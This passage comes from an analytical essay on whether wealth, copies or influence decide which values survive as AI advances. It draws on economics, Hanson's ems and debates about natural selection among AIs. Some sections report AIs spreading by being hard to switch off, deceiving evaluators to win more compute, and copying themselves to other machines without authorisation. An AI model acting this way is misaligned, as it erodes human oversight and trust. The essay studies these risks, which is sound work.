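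Competition for wealth sometimes favours people with particular values. Someone who cares above all about her elderly parents has to spend her money while they are alive, but someone who wants a beautiful city to exist at some point in the next thousand years can wait. In a growing economy, a goal that can absorb any amount of money also helps. Keeping one valley unspoilt takes a limited sum, whereas there is no limit to what could be spent on having as many happy people as possible. The second goal therefore has an advantage in competition for wealth, as does wanting as many statues as possible.

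### If machines do all the work

In Becker's model, the impatient lose all their capital but can still live on wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel ask what would happen to the distribution of wealth if machines could do every job. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to increase without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

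They think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital needed workers to use it. When rich people built up more capital, each unit of it earned less, while workers became more valuable because they had more tools, so part of the benefit went to wages. With full automation, capital can produce without workers. It can then keep earning as it accumulates, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%, though people might still earn high wages in absolute terms.

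According to Trammell and Patel, inequality would stop rising if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Even then, the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, would settle at about 0.95. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising, because some people will probably go on saving more than others and large investors have access to better opportunities.

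They predict that the earth will belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by the Kelly rule and can commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same. They explicitly reject the view that people with high birth rates will inherit it. Their list closely matches what the older models reward, except that superior judgement is almost absent. If everyone can buy the same AI advice for the same price, accuracy no longer separates investors with equal budgets, so I drops out of the survival index, and patience and appetite matter more.

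Commitment matters because a family that squanders its fortune could never earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to set up trusts that stop descendants from spending quickly, and charitable foundations that spend slowly to own a growing share of wealth. American law requires foundations to pay out 5% of their assets a year, but that would hardly restrain them if returns were many times higher. The wealth devoted to a value written into such a foundation's charter could grow for as long as the trustees, or the AIs that replace them, follow the charter.

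The forecast depends on capital replacing labour almost completely. In *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, a Forethought interview about the essay, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating and what the data show so far.

A commenter on the essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how humans could gradually lose control of society, objected that AIs will probably end up owning the capital. Fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and AIs will know more about them than human investors do. The human share would then fall to roughly zero, however patient people were. The objection is much weaker if the AIs are obedient, since the better-informed AI would be working for a human owner. But it still weakens the case that starting out rich is an advantage, because a family with a great fortune in the wrong assets could miss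 the new kinds of capital and fall behind a poorer family whose AI found them early.

The same reader objected that Trammell and Patel treat people's preferences as fixed, although culture changes them. This objection is the more serious one for a forecast about values, because heirs who keep the founder's saving habits may still drop the founder's purposes. A strict trust can slow that change, but it holds the heirs to wishes they may no longer share.

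Taxes could overturn this forecast. Trammell and Patel think almost the only way to contain inequality would be a progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries. They think this would be hard to arrange, because robot factories could move to wherever taxes were lowest. But they write that if governments permanently capped the ratio of the highest income to the median, the future could belong to people with high birth rates after all. A patient family could then no longer keep increasing its share by saving, but a large family could still increase its share by having more members, each with their own income.

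## Does the number of copies of an agent measure anyone's success?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, writes that having and raising a child takes nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of parenting and schooling, and the child inherits only half of each parent's genes. An AI could copy itself exactly, and the copy could start work immediately. If copying an accountant who runs on a computer took an hour, and each copy could also be copied, one accountant could become more than a million in 20 hours, given enough computers.

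Copies of a digital agent are easy to count, carry the original's values without error, and need no time to mature, so their number looks like the natural measure of the agent's fitness. But every copy has to run on a computer that someone owns.

### Copying until the last copy only pays its way

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy of "ems", his name for the emulated human minds that Bostrom called uploads. An em has the skills and habits of the person whose brain it emulates. A firm can train one em for a job and then copy it a million times.

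Suppose ems work a mine, and running each one costs £10 a day in hardware and power. Because they all dig the same seam, each extra em adds less than the one before, and four times as many ems produce only twice as much ore. When there are 2,500 ems, one more adds £20 of ore a day, so competing ems can each earn £20. An em that earns twice what it costs to run can pay for a copy of itself, and the copy can offer to work for £19. The wage falls as more copies are made, and copying stops at 10,000 ems, when the last one adds only the £10 it costs to run. If the running cost then halves, copying resumes until there are 40,000.

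| Ems | Daily cost of running one | Daily wage of each | What all the ems have left after running costs | Mine owner's daily income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | £10 | £20 | £25,000 | £50,000 |
| 10,000 | £10 | £10 | £0 | £100,000 |
| 40,000 | £5 | £5 | £0 | £200,000 |

The number of ems rises sixteenfold between the first row and the last, and their spare income falls to zero. The mine owner's income quadruples, although the owner has made no copies.

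In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson added two things to the wage: a share of the cost of training, which is tiny when a million copies split it, and whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. If only one em could do the job, it could keep its wage high by refusing to let anyone copy it. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once ems of 1,000 different people are competing. Restrictions on copying could prevent this, but he thinks they would require strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

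Owning the ems would not bring much profit either. Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes a comparison with medieval Europe, where serfdom had died out by 1300 because hiring a free worker cost hardly more than keeping a serf. The profit goes to whoever owns what nobody can copy, which in the example is the mine. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* predicts that land and energy will be the main limits in the long run.

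Humans in Hanson's forecast can't earn wages, but their total wealth rises fast because the whole economy grows fast. In a conversation that the economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib, Hanson agreed that a tiny minority of humans might keep a high standard of living while most of our descendants, the machines, live near subsistence. Measured by headcount, humans have lost almost completely. Their share of wealth has also fallen, but by less, and each of them may be richer than before.

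It is also unclear how to count ems. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so hardware that runs one em at a thousand times human speed could instead run a thousand at human speed. Most ems are also temporary. An em with a busy day ahead can make copies in the morning that each do one task and then end or retire. There would be many more ems at noon than at midnight, though the same people would own the same things.

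More copies could still mean more wealth if the copies pool their earnings. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a clan, and expects clans to act as units of finance. A clan of a million ems that each earn £1 a day more than they cost would have £1 million a day to invest. But when wages are near subsistence that margin is small, and a clan of ten ems that owned a few good mines could invest as much.

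### Selection on the AIs themselves

Hanson writes about ems competing for work, while Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies natural selection to AIs in general. He defines an AI's fitness as its "degree of propagation" and argues that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They will vary, because users want different things from them. Later AIs will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate what already works. And some designs will spread faster than others.

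An AI can spread by being useful, by only seeming useful, by being hard to switch off, or by gaining resources. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

That conclusion is about influence, while the definition was about propagation. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers shows that propagation need not bring influence. Google's Chrome beat Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built its new browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Each time somebody installs Edge, that technology propagates, but Google may lose a user. The code doesn't control what either company does. To get from many copies to influence, Hendrycks's argument requires AIs that act for themselves, or people who hand over decisions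 to them. He argues for both, on the grounds that competition will push firms and armies to delegate.

The main published objection, made by Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, is that what selection favors depends on who controls reproduction. Dog breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience. Those dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do, since they vary, inherit their temperaments and leave different numbers of offspring. So the conditions alone don't predict selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection by these minimal conditions but draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents. They add that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because an army might breed AIs to kill.

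Farm animals also show that a numerous species can have little power. Boudry and Friederich report that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals. Cattle are very successful by number of offspring, but farmers decide how many there will be, what they eat and when they die.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that human control offers less protection than this. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of very complex AIs can test only how the AIs behave and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AIs copied themselves to other machines without authorisation. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that farmers bred animals for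 millennia by looking only at their outward traits. He also denies that today's AIs deceive people for their own benefit, because the success of a deployed model's deceptions doesn't affect its future propagation. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Boudry's claim about deception seems too strong. A single conversation may not affect which models a company develops next, but thousands of satisfied users probably do. Harris (2026) models this kind of selection in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In the model, AIs design their successors, and each AI's fitness is measured by a resource, the computing power that humans give its descendants. If fooling the evaluators adds to an AI's score, selection favours both real ability and deception. For example, an honest AI whose work is worth 6 points gets less computing power for its descendants than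 one whose work is worth 5 but that gains 2 more through deception. Harris suggests relying on objective tests instead of human judgment.

Success in this model also depends on generations beyond the next. Suppose one AI gets enough computing power for four successors, but each of its descendants gets enough for only one. Another AI and all its descendants each get enough for two. The first line is ahead by four to two after one generation, but the lines are level after two, and the second is ahead by eight to four after three. Harris proves that fitness need not rise over time, because an AI may design worse successors. Fitness approaches the highest level the AIs can reach if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a successor that keeps reproducing as its parent does.

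### Language models that reproduce

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether very small language models can evolve. Each model writes a text that is both a program that builds a new model and the data that the new model learns to write in turn. The models sometimes make mistakes in the text, which act as mutations. A sandbox prevents the models from copying their parent's file.

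Hintze deliberately started a population of 100 with a model that copied itself badly. Every model had the same computing budget, which it used first for its own training and then to produce offspring. Over 16 generations, the proportion of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, mainly because of one mutation that made the model wider and another that made it learn faster.

In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents according to how little they trained. A mutant that hardly trained at all took 99 of the 100 places as a parent in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. Counting offspring would have overstated the mutant's success, just as counting hatchlings overstates the success of the bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed.

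Hintze also followed single lines of descent that carried extra material. One carried a short story that no part of the program used. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and many of its words. Two deletions had cut it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, so every later copy took fewer resources to make. Another line carried 100 facts and could eventually answer 84 of the questions. A third carried the controls for a simple game, and Hintze selected the offspring that played best. This line played perfectly by step 107.

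This is a small measured case of value erosion, if we treat the story as a value that does nothing for its holder. But the losses began with copying errors, and an AI that copies its own file makes none. Hintze concludes that such an AI replicates without evolving. Exact copying would not stop selection among AIs that already differ, though. As Harris notes, selection without mutation raises average fitness until only the fittest of the original types are left. So if only some AIs start out with a taste for stories, those AIs could still disappear.

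The experiment used models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Leading models are vastly larger, and Hintze thinks their cost would make it easy to detect one that was spreading secretly.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

When AIs are obedient, their copies run on the owner's computers and serve the owner's aims. Each copy is then an expense, like a haulier's lorry. If the mine owner also owned the ems, it would still make sense to stop at 10,000, because with 15,000 the extra ore would be worth less than the extra running costs, and the daily profit would fall from £100,000 to about £95,000. If the shop whose assistant runs four hundred copies found a better model that could serve the same customers with forty, it would run fewer copies and make more profit.

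A large number of agents may run for only a short time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that solved the problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, had about 10,000 agents working at once. The group finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, so even an agent that worked from beginning to end would have run for less than four days. If all 10,000 had done so, they would have worked for about a hundred years in total.

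During the run, OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other problems. It also switched its agents to a newer version of the model as soon as one was available. The number of copies of the older version fell from thousands to zero in the middle of the project, but OpenAI would not have seen this as a defeat, because it was getting closer to a solution.

The size of the group also doesn't measure how much it achieved. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents produced on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI used an internal model whose costs are unknown. OpenAI gained a proof, publicity and knowledge of what its model could do, and it would have gained the same from a hundred agents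 if they had been enough.

The number of copies can still be useful evidence about their owner. Somebody who can run 10,000 capable agents at once must have access to a lot of computing power. But the count matters only as a sign of that computing power, which the owner would still have if the machines sat idle for a week.

### What would make copies count?

The number of copies would matter in itself if each new copy gave its owner something new, such as a claim on property. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, raises the case in which humans and digital minds receive resources from a common pool. Suppose a city of 1,000 people shares £1 million a year equally among its residents, including digital ones. Somebody who makes 9,000 copies of an agent can collect 90% of the money. Copying would then be a way to take wealth from others, and anyone who refused to copy would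 fall behind.

Votes could have the same effect. If every em had a vote, an owner could create 10,000 voters on the morning of an election and delete them that evening. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, and suggests that weighting votes by speed is feasible. Since faster ems cost more to run, voting power would then roughly follow spending on hardware, and making more but slower copies would not gain an owner more voting power.

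Legal standing might reduce the number of copies, because an assistant made for an afternoon's work would become a permanent expense if it had a right to go on running. The expense need not be large, since Hanson expects that retired ems could run slowly at very little cost. But copies with this right would last, so their number would better indicate who had a continuing claim on resources.

As long as the copies are obedient, all these rights benefit their owner. For the count to measure the success of the AIs themselves, they would need aims of their own that favour being numerous, and they could have aims that don't. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. In a comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader pointed out that individuals created by someone else need not care about reproduction. A digital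 society might design its members to be uninterested in it, to avoid conflict. An AI that wanted a particular theorem proved or forest left standing might be content with one copy or none.

### Many small replicators and a few large landowners

The reader who replied to *On Evolved Values* with the example of territorial animals used "territory" to mean productive resources in general. The reader compared the many small replicators to gut bacteria and the few large landowners to planet-sized computers, and added that wealth is already very unequal.

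Suppose a million replicators each own one unit of computing power, and ten landowners each own a million units. The replicators make up 99.999% of all agents but own only about 9% of the computing power. The average agent therefore wants more copies of itself, but the ten landowners decide how the other 91% is used.

This arrangement lasts only if the landowners can keep the replicators out of their territory, or limit them once they are inside. Gut bacteria are harmless in the gut but can kill their host if they get into its blood. Replicators that copy themselves with occasional errors might also evolve much faster than a landowner could redesign its defences. But the landowner would control the electricity and could breed defenders that evolve just as fast. Boudry expects that we will need docile AIs to hunt down feral ones.

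The landowners would be under selection too, since those that lost their territory would drop out. But this selection would favour good defences, reliable allies and careful use of resources, and a landowner could do well for a million years without ever copying itself.

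## How does influence differ from wealth and numbers?

Influence is the ability to change what happens, and it doesn't require heirs, copies or money. For example, a landowner that holds its territory for a million years without ever copying itself still decides what happens there. The value erosion argument is about what the future will contain, such as whether there will still be music or privacy. Heirs and wealth matter to that question only if they help people shape the future, so it seems more direct to count influence.

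Influence is the hardest of the four quantities to use. We can count heirs and value a fortune, but we can't look up how much influence a bishop has. If we call people influential only because they got their way, we can't then use their influence to explain why they did.

### Do the influential prevail by definition?

Suppose one reformer wants a city to build trams, another wants motorways, and fifty years later the city has motorways. If influence means whatever determined the outcome, the second reformer was more influential, but "the more influential reformer won" means only that the city built motorways. If the city had built trams, the sentence would have been just as true of the first reformer. Under this definition, "values with less influential holders will disappear" could never turn out false, and it would give us no reason to expect any particular value to disappear.

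Critics of Darwin made the same complaint about "the survival of the fittest". If the fittest are those that survive, the phrase means that survivors survive. The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty answered in 1979 that fitness is a disposition, like the solubility of salt, which is soluble even when it hasn't dissolved. Likewise, if lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other later has children, the twins were still equally fit.

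On this account, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring we should expect it to leave in a given environment. An animal with an equal chance of leaving no young or four has a fitness of two, although it will never leave two. A biologist can estimate fitness from the animal's colouring, speed or resistance to disease before the breeding season starts. The estimate could be wrong, so we learn something when the animals judged fitter do leave more young.

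An average can still mislead, as it did for the gambler who staked everything on each toss of a favourable coin. We also have to specify what the disposition is a disposition to do, and over what period. In *Probability in Biology*, Millstein (2016) defends a version of Mills and Beatty's view in which fitness is relative to an environment, a population and a stated number of generations.

### Estimating influence before the result

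We could treat influence as a disposition too, but we would have to say what it is a disposition to do. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that we measure power as a difference between two probabilities. Adapted to influence, the measure is:

A's influence over X = P(X if A works for X) − P(X if A works against X)

Suppose a village is voting on a new bridge. If the doctor speaks for it, it has a 70% chance of passing, and if she speaks against it, 45%, so her influence over the result is 25 percentage points. The shopkeeper guesses which side will win each vote and joins it. He has never lost, but his influence is zero because the result would have been the same whatever he did. Dahl worried about senators who behave this way and compared them to chameleons.

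This measure doesn't depend on how the vote turns out. We could estimate the doctor's influence from earlier votes, or by asking villagers what they would do if she changed her mind, though the estimate could be wrong. Measuring influence this way requires a comparison with something that didn't happen, which is much harder than counting heirs.

This measure also covers only one outcome at a time. Suppose the landlord has 10 points of influence over the bridge, the school and the rents. Whether he is more influential than the doctor depends on how much each of these matters, and the villagers may disagree about that. We can use prices to compare cows with a field, but having one's way about a school has no market price.

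Shares of influence may not add up to 100%. If a safe opens only with two keys, each keyholder has complete power to keep it shut. Influence can also change abruptly when numbers hardly change. Suppose three parties have 49, 48 and 3 seats in a parliament of 100. Any two of them make a majority, so the smallest party has as many ways of forming one as the largest. If two seats then pass from the second party to the first, the first has a majority of its own, and the smallest party can no longer decide any vote, even though it still has three seats.

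The Price equation uses averages over a population, so it needs units that we can add up. We can add up people or money, but usually not influence.

### Moving prices with almost no money

Influence can also outlast the wealth that produced it. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) proved that traders can keep affecting prices after losing nearly all their money, contrary to what economists had long assumed.

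The first example is an economy with a single stock. The stock will pay one dividend between 0 and 1, and larger dividends are more likely than smaller ones. Investors can also hold a bond that always pays 1, and they quote prices in units of this bond. If all the investors are ordinary investors with logarithmic utility, the stock costs 0.5.

Now a newcomer buys the right to 99.9% of the economy's output in the one-in-a-million case that the dividend falls below 0.001, and a small fixed amount in all other cases. By the formulas of Kogan and colleagues, this takes only about 0.3% of the economy's wealth, but it cuts the stock price to about 0.25.

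He needs so little money because the economy would produce so little in that event. What he buys still matters a great deal to everyone else, because they would have almost nothing left and even a little more would be worth a lot to them. A bond would still pay in full then, while the stock would pay almost nothing. Investors therefore want bonds more than before, and the stock loses half its value relative to bonds.

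Traders who are too pessimistic about the economy make bets like this without meaning to affect anything. In one of the paper's numerical examples, if we take each period to be a year, the economy grows by 5% a year on average, with random yearly swings of 15%, and the stock pays out only after 400 years. One trader knows the true growth rate, while the other thinks it is 0.5%. They start with equal wealth, and both have logarithmic utility.

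If the random swings cancel out, the pessimist owns about 0.1% of all wealth after 150 years, but the stock trades at about a ninetieth of the price it would have without him. After 200 years he owns about 0.01%, and the price is still only half what it would be without him. After 250 years, his effect on the price is down to about 1%. He holds less stock than the other trader for a very long time, without borrowing heavily or taking extreme positions, so he would own most of the remaining wealth if the economy did terribly.

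The result depends on what the mistaken trader believes. Strong optimists have no lasting effect on the price. They bet on booms, when other people have plenty and care less about having a little more. Moderate optimists can have a lasting effect if both traders' γ is above 1, but then they also end up with nearly all the wealth.

Whether influence outlasts wealth also depends on what counts as an effect. In the 2006 model, nobody consumes anything until the final date, and the influence lasts for only a fixed fraction of the economy's life. In their later paper, *Market Selection*, Kogan and colleagues let people consume throughout, in an economy with no final date. Their stricter test compares the prices of claims on future consumption with those in a reference economy where the two traders have the same beliefs. The reference economy can start with a different division of wealth, so the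 test separates the effect of a trader's current beliefs from the effect of losses long ago. By this test, the same upper limit on γ that lets accurate forecasters win also ends the other traders' influence in the long run. Without that limit, the others may keep some influence even when their share of consumption is close to zero, depending on how much that share fluctuates.

Someone with a tiny share of wealth can still have influence, although wealth and influence permanently diverge only under narrow conditions. That influence may also do little for the holder's values. A pessimistic trader who lowers a stock's price doesn't want the price to be low, and he gives better-informed traders a bargain, so he changes what happens without bringing about anything he values. For the value erosion argument, we should count only influence that promotes its holder's values, as Dahl's measure does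 when we apply it to outcomes the holder wants.

### Turning money into votes

Political spending is a more familiar way to use money to change what happens. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, rival networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two largest networks. Leading the Future wanted light regulation, and its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and received large donations from the AI company Anthropic.

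*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the pro-safety groups spent $44.4 million and the industry's groups $27.9 million. The pro-safety groups also did much better, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), so the industry's poor results don't show that money buys little influence.

It is hard to tell how much either sum achieved, because Democrats did well for many other reasons and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Public First backed candidates from both parties, which allows a rough comparison. All four Democrats that Gage lists won, and four of the five Republicans lost. The money came from the same network and supported the same cause, so party probably mattered more than the donations. Two other pro-safety groups campaigned against a total of ten candidates, all of whom lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, since most of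 them were Republicans in a very bad year for their party.

The most expensive fight took place in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Stan adds that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If we count races, Public First lost to a network that had spent about half as much, but the district would have sent someone who favours AI safety to Congress whether Bores or Lasher won.

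A group can also improve its record by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway, as the shopkeeper does. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines a claim by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million in spending supported candidates who lost.

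Backing favourites can still be worthwhile, since a grateful winner may return the favour. Fear can also give a group influence. White writes that much of these groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' belief that the groups can end their careers, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's groups less after this election. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, and it may have lost a good deal of influence on election night without losing any of that money.

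Observers disagree about whether AI changed the result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, but Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll can't show who is right, because voters can honestly call AI a major factor even if they would have voted the same way without it.

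### What a larger campaign budget buys

One election is too little evidence for a general rule. In *It Takes Money to Make MPs*, Cagé and Dewitte (2025) studied British general elections from 1857 to 2017, using data on more than 34,000 candidates. They compared the same people at different elections, so that a candidate's lasting charm or ability would not look like an effect of spending. Candidates received about 1.1% more votes when their share of campaign spending in the constituency was one percentage point higher.

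For example, a candidate who won 20,000 votes with 40% of the local spending might expect about 2,200 more votes with 50%, if the relationship is causal and stays the same over that range. Cagé and Dewitte don't claim that the relationship is entirely causal, since a candidate who is becoming more popular may attract both donors and voters.

Their history also shows that the relationship between money and votes can change a great deal. In the 1860s and 1870s, an average candidate's campaign cost as much as 27 households earned in a year. By the most recent elections, it cost less than a fifth of one household's annual earnings. Yet the link between spending and votes grew stronger from the 1880s and peaked in the last three decades of the twentieth century, before weakening in the early 2000s. Local radio and broadband internet each strengthened this link in the places they reached, perhaps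 because local media amplified the campaigns by reporting on them.

*The petit effect of campaign spending on votes* (François, Visser and Wilner, 2023) finds smaller effects. It uses changes in campaign finance rules that led extreme parties to spend more and moderate ones to spend less. Spending by incumbents had no statistically significant effect on votes, and spending by their challengers had only a small one.

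How many votes a campaign's money wins also depends on what the candidate stands for. *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* covers British and French elections from 1993 to 2017, and finds that radical and extreme parties gain much less from their spending than mainstream parties do, partly because of the stigma attached to voting for them. Two equally rich donors can therefore have unequal influence if they hold different values. If a value becomes less popular, its supporters may keep their share of wealth and still lose influence, because each pound they spend wins fewer votes. If a value is already close to what most people think, a small sum may win many votes.

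### Winning people over

A value can gain influence through persuasion even if its holder has neither money nor children. A teacher who takes on 20 new pupils a year for 30 years teaches 600 children. If one in twenty takes up her love of birds, she has passed it on to 30 people. This is what Sober meant by success through having students.

Persuasion can also change what happens without adding members to a group. Nine of the twelve founders of the committee that began campaigning against the British slave trade in 1787 were Quakers, a tiny religious group whose numbers had been falling for a century. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, though historians still argue about how much the campaign contributed. Hardly any of the people who had come to support the ban became Quakers, so counting Quakers would have missed the spread of one of their values.

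Such influence may not last. A teacher's former pupils may change their minds, and a later parliament can repeal a law. A fortune or a large family can keep giving someone new chances to act, but a person whose argument has gone out of fashion may have to persuade people again.

AI might make persuasion easier to buy. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked about political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue did so by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the listener or using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Between a third and a half of the change in opinion remained after a month.

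Conversations with models also shifted people's views of candidates. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published the same month, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points. The American effects were larger than researchers usually find for political video ads, though a 4-point shift changes few people's votes.

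These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than today's. They also paid people to take part in the conversation, whereas a persuader outside an experiment first has to get somebody to listen. Listeners may also have their own AI to check what they hear. The experiments measured opinions on policies and candidates, which are probably easier to change than a religion or a sense of duty. American television advertising likewise has more effect in races for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates and have weaker opinions of them.

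If AI persuasion works on a large scale, it could make influence depend more on wealth. Movements have always needed people who cared enough to spend their evenings talking to strangers, and a rich man with an unpopular cause could not easily hire such people. An AI can argue for any cause its owner chooses, in a million conversations at once. But these conversations are also cheap, so a poor movement could afford many of them. If both sides can buy as many as they like, people's attention and trust become the scarce resources. Wealthy people can get some of that attention by buying advertisements or owning the services people use every day. Trust is harder to buy, so a doctor whose neighbours have known her for thirty years may keep her influence.

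## Which currency decides among people whose AIs obey them?

On a family farm, the children may work the fields, guard them and one day inherit them. The same people then combine the three things Carlsmith separated with the example of the hired guard: labour, the values that direct it and what those values are about. With obedient AIs, a family could get its fields ploughed and guarded whether it had six children or none.

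The family might still want children for their own sake, and someone would still have to tell the AIs what to do, but one person can do that. The principal also need not be a family. It could be a firm with a board, a foundation with a charter, or a person who never aged and directed the same fortune for a thousand years. Carlsmith doubts that a preference for human priests and poets would keep human workers in demand, because their customers would also need a source of income.

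An extra heir would then bring a family only what other people grant to each person, such as a vote, a pension or a right to inherit. Whether numbers, wealth or something else decides among principals therefore depends on the rules they compete under and whether anybody enforces them. The table compares five settings, assuming everyone's AIs are equally good and obedient.

| Setting | What decides | Why | Values it rewards |
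|---|---|---|---|
| Secure property | Resource share | Income goes to owners, and nobody can take it from them | Patience, and goals that can wait |
| One person, one vote, with redistribution | Number of people | Each person brings a vote and a share of the taxes | Wanting many children, keeping them loyal, winning converts |
| Insecure property | Capacity for force | Owners keep only what they can defend | Readiness to arm and to strike first, loyalty to allies |
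| Open frontier | Speed of expansion | Whoever arrives first owns what is there | Haste, and little attachment to places already settled |
| Copies with legal rights | Number of copies | Each copy brings its owner a new claim | Willingness to copy without limit |

### Owners and voters

Suppose a country has 1,000 citizens and machines do all the work. A clan of 400 cousins owns a tenth of the country's wealth, the other 600 citizens own the rest, and all wealth earns the same return. If courts protect property and there are no taxes, the clan gets a tenth of the income. It would get the same tenth if it had 900 members, though each of them would be poorer. Its share can grow only if it saves a larger fraction of its income than the others do, which is why patience matters.

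Even under secure property, people might not get a future that they all want and could easily afford. Bostrom imagines a million people who would all like there to be conscious, playful beings in the distant future. Suppose a fund to ensure this costs £1 million, and each of them would happily pay £5 for the result. They would all gain if each gave £1. But one person's pound makes almost no difference, so each may decide to spend it on something else, and the playful beings disappear. Shares of wealth reflect what people pay for, which can leave out things that benefit everybody.

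Now suppose the country taxes all income at 50% and divides the proceeds equally among its citizens. The clan keeps half of its own tenth and receives 40% of the taxes, so it gets 25% of all income. If it grows to 900 members while the others stay at 600, it gets 35%. It then also has a majority, and if it votes to raise the tax to 80%, it gets half of all income.

Children bring in money under these rules even though they don't work. Firms and foundations can't vote, so they have to persuade people who can. Large families have the advantage only if their children keep the family's values, and it is unclear how much such families would change the population as a whole. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi calls this an open question and recommends a paper that disputes the claim that population growth must eventually speed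 up.

### Force, speed and copies

Where nobody protects property, owners have to defend it themselves. Large families used to have an advantage because armies needed soldiers. With obedient AIs, force depends mainly on how much wealth an owner turns into weapons, so rich owners usually start ahead. But suppose one owner has 90 units of wealth and spends 5% on arms, while another has 10 and spends 60%. The poorer owner has 6 units of arms against 4.5, and could take everything by striking before the richer one had time to respond.

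The result would be different if defence were much easier than attack. If an attacker needed three times as many arms as the defender, the poorer principal would need 13.5 units, more than it owns. Owners could then keep their property without a court, and resource share would decide again.

A large family might even be at a disadvantage in a war. Carlsmith points out that if good values require people to protect frail biological humans, those people have a weakness their rivals may lack. A clan of 900 has to protect every member's body, whereas a foundation can spread its computers over fifty sites and keep backups.

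On an open frontier, what matters most is who arrives first. Assadi explains in the interview that nothing can travel faster than light, so the first group to pass through a region of space may gain a lasting advantage over everyone behind it. Suppose two principals send ships in every direction, and one has ships that are 1% faster but leaves ten years later. The slower ships are ahead for about the first thousand years. After that, the faster ships reach every new star first, and the slower ones find nothing left to claim. The farther a star is from home, the more speed matters relative to a head start. Neither would matter much if the principals divided the stars by treaty before anyone left and then kept to it.

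If copies have legal rights, the rule that favoured large families can end up harming them. The city that shares £1 million a year equally among its residents would then have to include digital ones. With 1,000 human residents and no digital ones, each gets £1,000. If a digital resident costs £50 a year to run, competing owners have a reason to keep making copies until there are 20,000 residents and each gets £50. A human who needs £500 a year for food can no longer live on the payment.

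### What an extra worker still brings in

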